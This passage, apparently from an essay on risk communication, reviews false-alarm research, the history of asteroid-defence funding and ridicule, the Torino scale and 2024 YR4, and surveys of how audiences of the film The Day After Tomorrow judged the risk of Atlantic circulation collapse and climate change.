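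Statisticians can count car crashes, so people had no reason to doubt Slovic's figures. When the probability of a catastrophe rests on expert judgment, a listener may suspect that the speaker made the number up. The speaker then has to explain how the experts reached their estimate and how much they disagree, an explanation that none of these experiments required.

### False alarms

People may stop listening to someone whose last warning did not come true. In the laboratory, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. They showed less fear at the next warning.

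Evidence from real storms is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher recent false-alarm rates. A one-standard-deviation increase in that rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996, few said that an earlier false alarm had influenced whether they left.

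False alarms may do less to discourage people from following warnings if the warnings include a probability. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, and it sometimes recommended salt when no frost came. Making false alarms slightly rarer had little effect on whether people followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the chance of freezing.

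That finding may apply to warnings of catastrophe, because a correct warning about a small risk usually looks like a false alarm. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost as likely if the warning was right as if there was no danger, so they should hardly change anyone's mind. But they would prove wrong a speaker who had said the disaster was certain to happen within the decade.

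Listeners may not reason this way, and storm research cannot show whether they do. People in tornado-prone areas hear many warnings a year and learn within hours whether each was right, but someone warned about an asteroid or an engineered virus may wait decades to find out. By then, they may remember only that a scientist once predicted the end of the world.

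## Asteroid defence and the giggle factor

By the early 1990s astronomers could estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth and had a fair idea of how to stop one, but many officials found the subject funny. The giggle factor is the laughter or embarrassment that a subject provokes among officials and scientists, which discourages them from taking it up. Don Yeomans, who managed NASA's programme for tracking near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's), recalled in an interview how people reacted when astronomers proposed looking for dangerous ones: "People would laugh and say, 'Yeah, when was the last time?'" (quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon*, 2013).

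Astronomers had few recent examples to offer because hardly anyone was looking. Yeomans told Goss, in *Vermin of the Skies*, that before the 1990s asteroids passed unseen every two weeks. Ridicule could keep itself going. Officials avoided a subject that made people laugh, so astronomers had little money to search and found few asteroids. With few discoveries, a tiny budget and no office in charge, the danger looked even less serious to the next official.

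People joked about asteroid defence before the space agency took an interest in it. In 1967 an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to work out how to stop Icarus, a real asteroid that would pass the Earth the following year. According to *The students who developed a plan to stop Armageddon* (Degroot, 2025), people on campus suggested building a big trampoline. The 21 students proposed sending up to six Moon rockets with hydrogen bombs to push the asteroid aside, and estimated that the plan had a 71 percent chance of success. At least 30 newspapers covered it, but Icarus missed, people lost interest once the danger had passed, and no government paid for a search. Ridicule was probably not the main reason, since the press had taken the students seriously.

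### The odds and the damage

The danger depends heavily on size, because small asteroids are far more common than large ones. The table combines figures from Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013), PBS's *Why Can't We Prevent An Asteroid Strike?* and the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' hearing briefing, *From Detection to Deflection* (2025).

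| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Damage | Share already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 m | About 300 years | Could destroy a city, though most hit the sea or empty land | Under 8% of those over 50 m |
| 140 m | About 30,000 years | An explosion of 50 to 500 megatons, devastating a region | About 44% of those over 140 m |
| 1 to 2 km | About 500,000 years | Harvests could fail worldwide, threatening civilisation | About 95% of those over 1 km |

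Over an 80-year lifetime, the chance that a 140-metre asteroid hits somewhere on Earth is about 1 in 375. The chance for one large enough to threaten civilisation is about 1 in 6,000. Both figures are averages for all asteroids, including those that astronomers have found and know will miss.

Clark Chapman, an astronomer who spent years trying to get the subject taken seriously, told Congress that an American's chance of dying in an impact was about 1 in 20,000, the same as in an airliner crash. In this testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman (1998) also compared impacts with floods (1 in 30,000) and tornadoes (1 in 60,000). But aircraft crash every year, while almost all of the asteroid risk comes from one event that could kill more than a billion people. His colleague David Morrison, a NASA astronomer who was once dismissed as a crank, according to Newsweek, saw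 a problem with such comparisons. In *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, Morrison (2005) calls the average number of deaths per year "meaningless to most people" and says the useful question is when and where the next impact will happen.

Astronomers can work out whether any asteroid they find will hit Earth by calculating its orbit decades ahead, and nearly all will miss. A search therefore removes most of the risk at little cost, even if nobody ever builds a rocket to deflect an asteroid.

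### From the dinosaurs to Spaceguard

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found that a layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained an unusual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Most scientists outside palaeontology came to accept the idea, especially after geologists recognised a huge buried crater in Mexico in 1991.

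The theory made impacts respectable as an explanation of the past, but scientists were slower to discuss them as a present danger. Chapman (1998) recalls in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that he and Morrison offered a paper on the modern hazard to a 1988 conference about impacts and extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. These scientists already believed that a large asteroid had hit the Earth and that others would follow, but they seem to have worried that being associated with the modern hazard would damage their own subject's reputation.

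Ridicule does not seem to explain every delay. In 1981 NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on the danger asteroids pose to civilisation, and the participants drafted a 90-page report that never came out. Some people suspected that NASA had buried it because it discussed using nuclear weapons in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

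In 1989 a small asteroid, now called Asclepius, passed the Earth. NASA called it a near miss in a press release and implied that it would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. This was wrong, because its orbit does not quite cross the Earth's, but the story made headlines around the world. The same year Chapman and Morrison published a book on cosmic catastrophes, and Morrison briefed congressional staff. The professional society of American aerospace engineers then lobbied for a better search. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. The near miss helped these people get attention, but the committee's instruction also depended on George Brown, a congressman with a physics degree, and his aide Terry Dawson, who kept returning to the subject.

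When Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists made fun of him, and he reportedly became angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. Quayle was already a favourite target of comedians, so another politician might have been mocked less, but few would have wanted to take the risk.

Morrison chaired the committee that studied the search. The committee took the name "Spaceguard" from *Rendezvous with Rama*, a 1973 science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke in which an asteroid hits Italy and governments set up a warning system. The name was a bold choice, because people already laughed at the subject. The Spaceguard report of 1992 proposed six new telescopes, for $50 million plus about $10 million a year, to find 90 percent of the asteroids over a kilometre wide within 25 years.

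A second workshop, on deflection, did the cause more harm than the name did. It met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and excluded reporters. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, attended along with others who had worked on "Star Wars", the missile defence programme of the 1980s. Some participants proposed shooting down small asteroids that burn up harmlessly anyway, and others discussed antimatter. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the report. Journalists suspected that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy after the Cold War, and The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

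NASA then distanced itself from both reports, printing a minimal number of copies and issuing no press releases. In 1992 it had reportedly set aside $1.5 million to improve existing searches, but by 1993 less than $500,000 remained. Chapman blames this "at least partly" on the giggle factor and on the quarrel over Teller's ideas. He also reports that the NASA official in charge of exploring the solar system saw the search as a competitor to basic research. That official would have had a reason to refuse the money even without the giggle factor.

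In his opening remarks at a congressional hearing in March 1993, Brown admitted that members new to the subject tended to be sceptical and that none of their constituents had ever died in an impact (reproduced in Morrison 1999, *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*). Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator, and her colleagues wrote in a 1994 chapter that some members still doubted the threat after the hearing, and that those who accepted it felt no urgency (reproduced in Cosmic Tusk's *Adults in Charge?*). Overcoming disbelief would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

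### A comet hits Jupiter

In 1993 Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy discovered a comet that had broken into pieces and was heading for Jupiter. Garver and her colleagues saw a chance to educate the public "without terrorizing anyone". When the pieces hit in July 1994, they left dark spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes in their gardens. The pictures spread over the new World Wide Web and stayed in the news for a week.

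Experts learned little from the collision about the odds of an impact on Earth. They had already estimated those odds from craters and asteroid counts, and Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often than Earth. But anyone who asked "When was the last time?" could now be pointed to an actual event rather than a film. In Chapman's view, the comet turned impacts from a theoretical curiosity into a real possibility in people's minds.

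Congress asked NASA for a search plan before the last pieces of the comet had landed. Several later accounts, including *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* by Landis, Johnson and Fast, therefore credit the comet with starting the programme. But the comet seems to have changed people's beliefs more than their willingness to pay, and funding took much longer. Shoemaker, again overcommitted, delivered the plan nearly a year later, when the excitement had faded and Dawson had left the committee. The plan was much cheaper than Morrison's, at a total of about $60 million, but NASA recommended against starting it because of pressure on its budget, and Congress held no hearings.

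### The alarm and the films of 1998

On 11 March 1998 the astronomer Brian Marsden announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to Earth in 2028 and had a small chance of hitting it. Newspapers around the world led with the story. A day later astronomers withdrew the warning, and the press reported that photographs from 1990 had ruled out a collision.

Chapman told Congress that the mistake was more embarrassing than that, because observations astronomers had put on the internet more than two months earlier already showed that the asteroid would miss. The few people who calculated orbits, part-time at best, had not examined them. Underfunding by officials thus contributed to an error that damaged the field's credibility. According to Exploratorium's *Exploring Space*, most astronomers still defended Marsden because his announcement had prompted colleagues to look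 for the old photographs.

Two Hollywood films followed within four months. The makers of *Deep Impact*, in which a comet threatens to wipe out humanity, took advice from the Shoemakers. *Armageddon*, in which Bruce Willis helps stop an asteroid the size of Texas, is scientifically absurd. Yeomans called both films "dreadful" but gave them part of the credit for NASA's search. In his account, quoted by Seattle Astronomy's *Avoiding asteroid armageddon* (2013), worried viewers contacted their representatives, who asked NASA what it was doing. Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world* suggests that the films helped convince some members of Congress to require the search for kilometre-wide asteroids.

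The order of events makes it unlikely that the films were the source of that goal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1994 | A House committee asks NASA to catalogue asteroids and comets over 1 km within ten years |
| By early 1998 | NASA puts a similar goal in its strategic plan, without funding, and arranges a meeting on expanding the search |
| 11 March 1998 | Marsden announces the possible impact of 1997 XF11 |
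| 17 March 1998 | NASA's meeting takes place |
| May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens, and NASA formally commits to the goal at a House hearing |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA announces an office for near-Earth objects |

The films could still have helped NASA to keep its promise. Before 1998 the agency spent about $1.4 million to $1.8 million a year on searches, and by the early 2000s it was spending about $3 million a year. But Chapman says the XF11 alarm revived interest in Congress, and the alarm and the films came too close together to separate their effects. Neither the earlier film *Meteor* (1979) nor NBC's expensive miniseries *Asteroid* (1997) led to a programme, though both were poor and the films of 1998 were hits.

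The films also aroused suspicion. An Associated Press reporter kept pursuing the theory that Marsden had created the alarm to publicise one of them, which Chapman calls unfounded. But there is no sign that the resemblance to a film made Congress less willing to act. By then, a scientist could answer "That's from a film" by pointing to the comet impacts on Jupiter. Warnings about dangers with no such example may be easier to dismiss.

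### What brought the larger budgets

NASA had found 90 percent of the kilometre-wide asteroids by the end of 2010, about two years late. In 2005 Congress had also told it to find 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020, but provided no money. For the next five years, NASA spent less on the whole search than on travel for its headquarters staff. Spending on the search then rose more than fortyfold in a decade (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*).

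| Fiscal year | Spending | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Four years had passed since the order from Congress |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | The White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | NASA planned to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | $98 million of this was for a test of deflection |

Casey Dreier works on space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. He argues that the case for an asteroid search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, and thinks the money came because asteroids had become useful to the astronaut programme. NASA's budget requests support this view, since they justified the search partly as a way to find destinations for astronauts. But an influential National Research Council report also appeared in 2010, so the astronaut programme may not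 fully explain the funding.

Dreier points out that the White House had settled its request to double the search budget for 2014 before an asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, on 15 February 2013. Many people nonetheless assume that the explosion caused the budget's growth. The asteroid was about 20 metres wide and exploded with the force of some 440,000 tons of TNT, breaking windows across the region and injuring more than 1,600 people. Nobody had seen it coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

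Chelyabinsk had a clearer effect on how people talked. At a House hearing the next month, Bill Posey, a Florida Republican, asked what NASA would do if a large asteroid were due to hit New York in three weeks. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, answered that people should pray. "No one laughed," Newsweek reported. Posey said he had supported asteroid defence back when people considered it "kooky". Some ridicule remained. PBS quotes a headline about the same hearings: "Congress Holds Asteroid Hearings, Because There Are No Other Problems." Since the 1980s the joke had changed to one about Congress's priorities, with asteroids accepted as real.

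In 2016 NASA created an office for planetary defence, which means finding dangerous asteroids and preventing impacts. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022) connect this new responsibility with growing concern associated with the Chelyabinsk meteor. The office made asking about asteroids less embarrassing because it was now part of somebody's job.

On 26 September 2022 a NASA spacecraft called DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and threatens nobody. The collision shortened the asteroid's orbit by about half an hour, which proved that people can move an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Critics could no longer say that the remedy existed only in films. But the test's success can't explain why DART was funded, because Congress had begun paying for it in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks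 Congress funded it early because the Maryland laboratory that managed DART had no other planetary mission to work on next.

### What the public thinks

In an early survey on asteroid impacts, reported in 1993, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that only 25 percent of people had heard of the danger. According to Chapman, respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists said about the risk but cautious about plans to act on it, especially military ones. Officials who feared being laughed at may therefore have overestimated how ridiculous the public found the science.

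More recent surveys show strong support for monitoring asteroids. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports that in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said monitoring asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, more than chose any other task. Another 30 percent called it a lower priority that NASA should still pursue. Democrats (64 percent) and Republicans (57 percent) largely agreed. Only 12 percent of Americans gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon. Pew had found similar support for monitoring in 2018, so DART's success in between does not seem to have raised it much.

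Pew asked people to rank NASA's tasks, so the answers do not show whether they would move money from hospitals to telescopes, think an impact is likely, or worry about one. A person may want NASA to watch for asteroids for the same reason they want a smoke alarm, which is worth having because it is cheap, even if they never expect to need it.

Experts also distinguish between whether the danger is real and how urgent it is. Chapman, who had campaigned for years, thought a larger search was worth its cost but that many other hazards, such as disease, accidents and war, deserved more urgent attention. At the 2013 hearing John Holdren, the president's science adviser, estimated that impacts kill an average of about 100 people a year, compared with a million for malaria and five million for tobacco. He added that this kind of average could not account for the value of civilisation.

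### The Torino scale

After the XF11 alarm, Chapman told Congress that scientists, officials and the public needed a common scale for announcing new discoveries, somewhat like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Richard Binzel of MIT had already drafted one. Astronomers adopted a version of it at a 1999 meeting in Turin, and it took the city's Italian name. The Torino scale combines the chance that an object will hit the Earth with the energy it would release, and gives the result as a whole number.

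| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that is extremely unlikely to hit |
| 2 to 4 | Worth astronomers' attention. A 3 means at least a 1% chance of local destruction, and a 4 at least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5 to 7 | A serious threat, but still uncertain |
| 8 to 10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) damage |

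The rating lets a journalist see at once that a newly found asteroid with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting is not front-page news. But because the rating combines two quantities, it does not show either one separately. Someone who hears only that an asteroid is "a 3 out of 10" may think it has a 30 percent chance of causing disaster. In 2005 astronomers changed the description of ratings 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events "meriting attention by astronomers". The new wording makes clear that astronomers are responsible for responding, without suggesting that the public should worry in the meantime.

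### 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide. In January its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose above 1 percent, giving it a rating of 3. This triggered a formal warning from NASA to other American agencies and to two international groups, one of astronomers and one of space agencies. NASA had never used the procedure before, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). By 18 February the chance had reached 3.1 percent, the highest that NASA had recorded for an asteroid of that size. By the end of the month it had fallen to 0.0004 percent.

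The European Space Agency had explained in January that such a probability often rises before it drops to zero. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1 percent. Better observations then shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent, although the asteroid has not changed course. When the line shrinks further and no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to almost zero.

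About 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 3 percent estimated chance of impact should turn out to miss, so the final drop did not mean the earlier figure was wrong. With XF11, by contrast, astronomers had announced a danger that their own data already ruled out. A newspaper reader could easily confuse the two cases, since both times the experts raised an alarm and then called it off.

NASA published the changing odds as observations came in. "We let the world see the science of planetary defense in action," Nicola Fox, its head of science, told Congress in May 2025. The Space Review describes some alarm online and people asking whether it was time to act, but also says the prospect of death from the skies was briefly a welcome distraction from other news. These impressions cannot show whether the episode made most people more or less willing to believe the next warning.

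Some politicians concluded that NASA should spend more. Near the peak of the scare Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator that December, wrote that planetary defence seemed "disproportionately underfunded". At the May hearing the Democratic congressman George Whitesides asked whether NASA should increase spending. But the White House had just proposed to cut NASA's budget for 2026 by 24 percent and its science programmes, which include planetary defence, by 47 percent, as Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan* reports. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave NASA about $24.4 billion, including about $7.25 billion for science, slightly less than the year before.

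Planetary defence struggled for money even after people stopped laughing at it. Its next large project is NEO Surveyor, a $1.2 billion space telescope designed to detect the heat of dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss. The mission needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA, whose other planetary missions were over budget, asked for only $40 million. Congress provided $90 million. In May 2025 the telescope was on course to launch as early as autumn 2027, seven years after Congress's deadline for finding the 140-metre asteroids.

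## Abrupt climate change and the disaster film

Global warming could weaken or shut down a system of Atlantic currents that carries heat towards Europe. In Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, the currents stop, a wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age begins within days. About one American in ten went to see it. Researchers surveyed audiences in several countries, and these surveys come closer than the experiments with labelled stories to testing how a science-fiction version of a danger affects belief in the real one.

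### The ocean current and the film

Scientists call this system the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface. In the far north it loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks, and returns south at depth. Rain and melting ice add fresh water, which makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The circulation then slows and brings less salt north, which makes the surface water even lighter. If this process became strong enough to sustain itself, the AMOC would have passed a tipping point.

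The film gets the start of this chain right. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, a study of its German audience, also compared its claims with the science of the time. They accepted that people are changing the climate, that polar ice will melt and that weather will become more extreme. They called a shutdown of the circulation contested but impossible to exclude. What the film adds after the shutdown is mostly wrong, as scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) explained in WHOI's *What’s After the Day After Tomorrow?*

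| In the film | According to the WHOI scientists |
|---|---|
| The climate changes within weeks | A change in ocean circulation would take decades at the very fastest |
| An ice age covers much of the Northern Hemisphere | The North Atlantic region would cool, and global warming could outpace even that |
| Hurricane-like storms from the Arctic freeze people with air at −150°F (−101°C) | Hurricanes need warm water, and the lowest temperature on record is −128.6°F (−89°C), in Antarctica |
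| A giant wave hits Manhattan | A storm surge is a rise in water over several hours. An intense hurricane could bring one of about 20 feet |

Emmerich had good dramatic reasons to choose ice. A rise of two to four degrees is hard to show on screen. A film editor told Yale Climate Connections (2014) that "people are as afraid of freezing to death as they are of sharks", whereas heat brings only "dead calm". Viewers had reason to doubt the instant ice age because it suited the drama, but they had no easy way to tell which parts of the film came from oceanographers and which from the screenplay.

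### The science in 2026

In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss whether the AMOC can collapse, has collapsed before, and will do so again. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report that the participants broadly agreed that warming will weaken the AMOC but disagreed about whether it has weakened since about 1850. Instruments have measured the circulation directly for only about 20 years, which is too short to separate the effect of warming from natural variation.

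Scientists used to think that the AMOC collapsed during cold periods near the end of the last ice age, and WHOI cited such episodes in 2004 as evidence that the climate can change within a decade. The workshop's participants also considered the evidence for a total collapse weaker than it once seemed, though the circulation almost certainly changed in strength and structure. The question officials asked about asteroids, "When was the last time?", therefore has a less definite answer for the AMOC now than it did in 2004.

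Models, however, have moved closer to the film's premise. WHOI wrote that no model predicted an abrupt shutdown in the near future. Some simulations now produce a collapse during this kind of warming, but researchers cannot say how likely one is. According to *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026), a team ran one model ten times and found a lasting collapse in two runs, which suggests a probability of 20 percent. With so few runs, a true probability anywhere between about 3 and 56 percent would be consistent with that result if the runs were independent. The model itself might also be wrong.

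Other researchers have searched ocean records for signs that the AMOC is losing stability. A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so slower recovery might be an early warning. Several studies suggest that the AMOC has become less stable in recent decades, but they cannot give a reliable probability of collapse by a particular date. The workshop's participants judged that these methods were not yet ready for real-world use, partly because of the risk of false alarms.

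The danger may depend on the speed of warming as well as the amount. A common estimate puts the threshold for AMOC collapse at 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8°C. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in a climate model. The AMOC remained stable up to 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose very slowly, by half a part per million a year, but collapsed at about 2°C when it rose faster. They trace the difference to a stabilising process in the ocean that works too slowly to keep up with the present rise in greenhouse gases.

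All of these estimates rely on models that may represent the AMOC badly. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (November 2026) proposes testing each step that leads to a collapse. A scientist can therefore honestly warn that the AMOC will probably weaken and might collapse, with severe consequences, but cannot give a date or an agreed probability. Listeners may remember the film, in which the collapse takes a week.

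### Audiences in Norwich and Germany

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But when people rated how likely they were to experience climate change in their lifetime, the average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Both changes were statistically significant but small, roughly 0.2 and 0.13 standard deviations.

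In Norwich, about 61 percent of individuals did not change their answer about how concerned they were about climate change, while 26 percent became more concerned and 12 percent became less concerned. Many could not become much more concerned, since the average was already above 4 out of 5. Concern also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which are unrelated to the plot, but not about poverty, AIDS or terrorism. The film seems to have made people uneasy about the environment in general.

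Reusswig and colleagues questioned 1,118 people in six German cities before and after the film. The share who called global climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 percent, although the researchers had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable.

| Answer in Germany | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
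| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The drop is smaller when the two "probable" answers are combined, from 91.0 to 88.6 percent. Most of the people who changed their minds went from very sure to fairly sure. That could still matter, because someone who is only fairly sure of a danger may be less willing to pay to prevent it.

But in this case they weren't. The share who thought humanity could still at least partly hold back climate change rose from about 45 to 55 percent. Fewer people wanted to wait for scientists to resolve uncertainties before acting. The share who considered effective measures expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62.4 to 70.9 percent, partly because fewer people believed such measures would be cheap and bring economic benefits. The share who thought climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 22.4 to 32.4 percent.

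Reusswig and colleagues conclude that the film increased willingness to act. This is a fair description of support for political action, but a less accurate one of what people were prepared to do themselves. When asked whether it was hard for them personally to do something about climate change, people gave much the same answers before and after the film. In Norwich, 44 percent said after the film that they would try to do more, and fewer than 5 percent thought there was no point in doing anything. Lowe and colleagues warn that such promises are easy to make on a questionnaire.

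The film made the danger seem less likely to viewers but increased their concern and their support for action. The outcomes also diverged in the invented survey about the old dam.

### Audiences in the United States and Balmford's survey

American viewers seemed to become more convinced about climate change. Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, received a grant to study the film. The grant summary published by the National Science Foundation (2004) predicts that the film will change how likely and severe people think the effects of climate change are, and lead them to expect abrupt changes instead of gradual warming. He ran national surveys a week before the release, a few weeks after it and four months later.

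In *The Day After Tomorrow*, an essay named after the film, Leiserowitz reports that 83 percent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. More than 80 percent of viewers expected more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72 percent of nonviewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age, and more willing to support climate policies. According to the Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*, they were also more likely to say that their next car would be fuel-efficient.

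*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz's article on the first two surveys, reports that both viewers and non-viewers expressed high concern about global warming but that fewer actively worried about it. He thinks this helps explain why Americans gave it a low priority when ranking it against other problems.

People who choose to see a film about climate change may already care more about it. Leiserowitz controlled for age, politics and similar characteristics, but people with the same politics can still differ in their interest in the climate. Another American poll that June, reported in *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation*, found that seeing the film made no significant difference to people's attitudes. The polls used different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but the disagreement is a reason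 to treat Leiserowitz's percentages with caution.

In Britain, the zoologist Andrew Balmford and his colleagues questioned some cinemagoers before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), people who had just seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary sum of money on reducing greenhouse gases, but they understood the science less well. Balmford's team concluded that the film had raised concern "at the price of reducing public understanding". Each person answered only once, so memories of earlier answers could not have influenced the results, as they might have in Norwich and Germany.

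The American and German results may be compatible. Leiserowitz asked about particular events, most of which the film shows, while Reusswig and colleagues asked about "global climate change" without saying what it would involve. After the film, the share of German viewers who named waves of cold among the most dangerous consequences of climate change rose by about 20 percentage points, and the share who named rising seas rose by 11. Fewer named heat and drought, which the film does not show. The film apparently made the events it shows more believable, as the availability heuristic would predict, while making viewers less sure about climate change as a whole.

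### Why viewers became less sure

One possible reason is that viewers thought of the film as fiction and came to see climate change as fiction too. If they had ignored the film, their opinions would not have changed. Their confidence fell, so they must have counted the film's implausibility against the real danger, as the absurdity heuristic predicts for a claim that sounds like a disaster film.

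Reusswig and colleagues reject this explanation because only about 10 percent of viewers said that the film had nothing to do with reality. Another 79 percent thought that it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, and 11 percent thought that it simply showed what science had found. Those who called it pure fiction were indeed more doubtful about climate change. About a third of them thought it improbable, compared with 9 percent of those who thought the film exaggerated. (They may have been doubtful before they arrived, and called the film fiction for that reason.)

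The 107 people who called the film pure fiction were too few to account for the result. The number who called climate change very probable fell by 178. Of the 107, 18 still thought climate change very probable afterwards, so this group can explain at most half of the fall. If its members had started with the same opinions as everyone else, they would explain only about 15 percent. But someone who says a film "exaggerates" is also discounting it to some degree, so the survey rules out complete dismissal as the main cause, but not partial dismissal.

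Reusswig and colleagues suggest instead that the film contradicted what viewers thought climate change was. Most Germans expected slow warming that would mainly harm distant countries in the future, but the film showed sudden cold in rich countries. Viewers who could not tell whether this was accurate may have thought that if climate change meant this, it was less certain to happen. When asked what they had learned, 19 percent of viewers mentioned the role of ocean currents and 15 percent mentioned cold or an ice age. Many had evidently never heard of either idea. Americans may have had similar expectations, since 45 percent of those in the June poll thought the effects of warming would be gradual.

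This explanation fits the evidence better, but nobody tested it directly, and Reusswig and colleagues call it speculative. It implies that the people most surprised by the ice age should have lost the most confidence, but they do not report whether this happened. A direct test would compare two equally far-fetched films, one about sudden cold and one about sudden heat. If only the first lowered perceived probability, the clash with expectations would be the cause.

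A month after the film, 11 viewers in Norwich took part in group discussions, and their comments suggest that both processes occurred. Some found it paradoxical that global warming could make anywhere colder. Others objected to the speed of the change, and one asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and said the film would have had more impact if viewers had known how scientific it was. Several thought they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC.

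Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up* (2021) could help to separate the explanations. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth in about six months, and the president and two television presenters treat them as a joke. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. The film makes no claims about what warming will do, so it cannot clash with what viewers expect of it. If the film also made climate change seem less probable, the likely cause would be the association with a disaster film. Netflix reported more than 150 million hours of viewing in a single week, then a record for a film on the service, but viewing figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A researcher would have to check that viewers understood what the comet stood for, and compare them with a similar group who watched something else.

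### What the surveys could not measure

None of the teams randomly assigned people to see *The Day After Tomorrow* or another film. Reusswig and colleagues considered adding a comparison group of people who had not seen it, but lacked the time and money. Without one, it is hard to rule out that people changed their answers because they had already thought about the questions once. This is unlikely to explain the whole German result, since 230 people moved from "very" to "rather probable" and only 63 moved the other way. It could more easily explain the much smaller changes in Norwich.

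The audiences had also selected themselves. In Norwich, 74 percent had come because they liked the trailer and only 5 percent because they were interested in climate change or the environment. In Germany, where people could give several reasons, 36 percent mentioned an interest in the climate. The German researchers said they were from an institute for climate research, which may have attracted sympathetic people and encouraged them to sound committed. The Norwich researchers mentioned only their university, to avoid seeming to be environmentalists.

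The follow-ups were small. Reusswig and colleagues reached 101 of the same people by telephone about four weeks later. Of these, 48 had called climate change very probable before the film, 30 straight after it, and 33 on the telephone, so the loss of confidence had mostly lasted. Other effects did not last. Fewer people thought climate measures would be cheap and profitable straight after the film, but by the time of the call more thought so than before the film. In Norwich, members of the discussion groups said they had felt an urge to act but everyday life had taken over. A few said they recycled more, and others complained that the film had not told them what to do.

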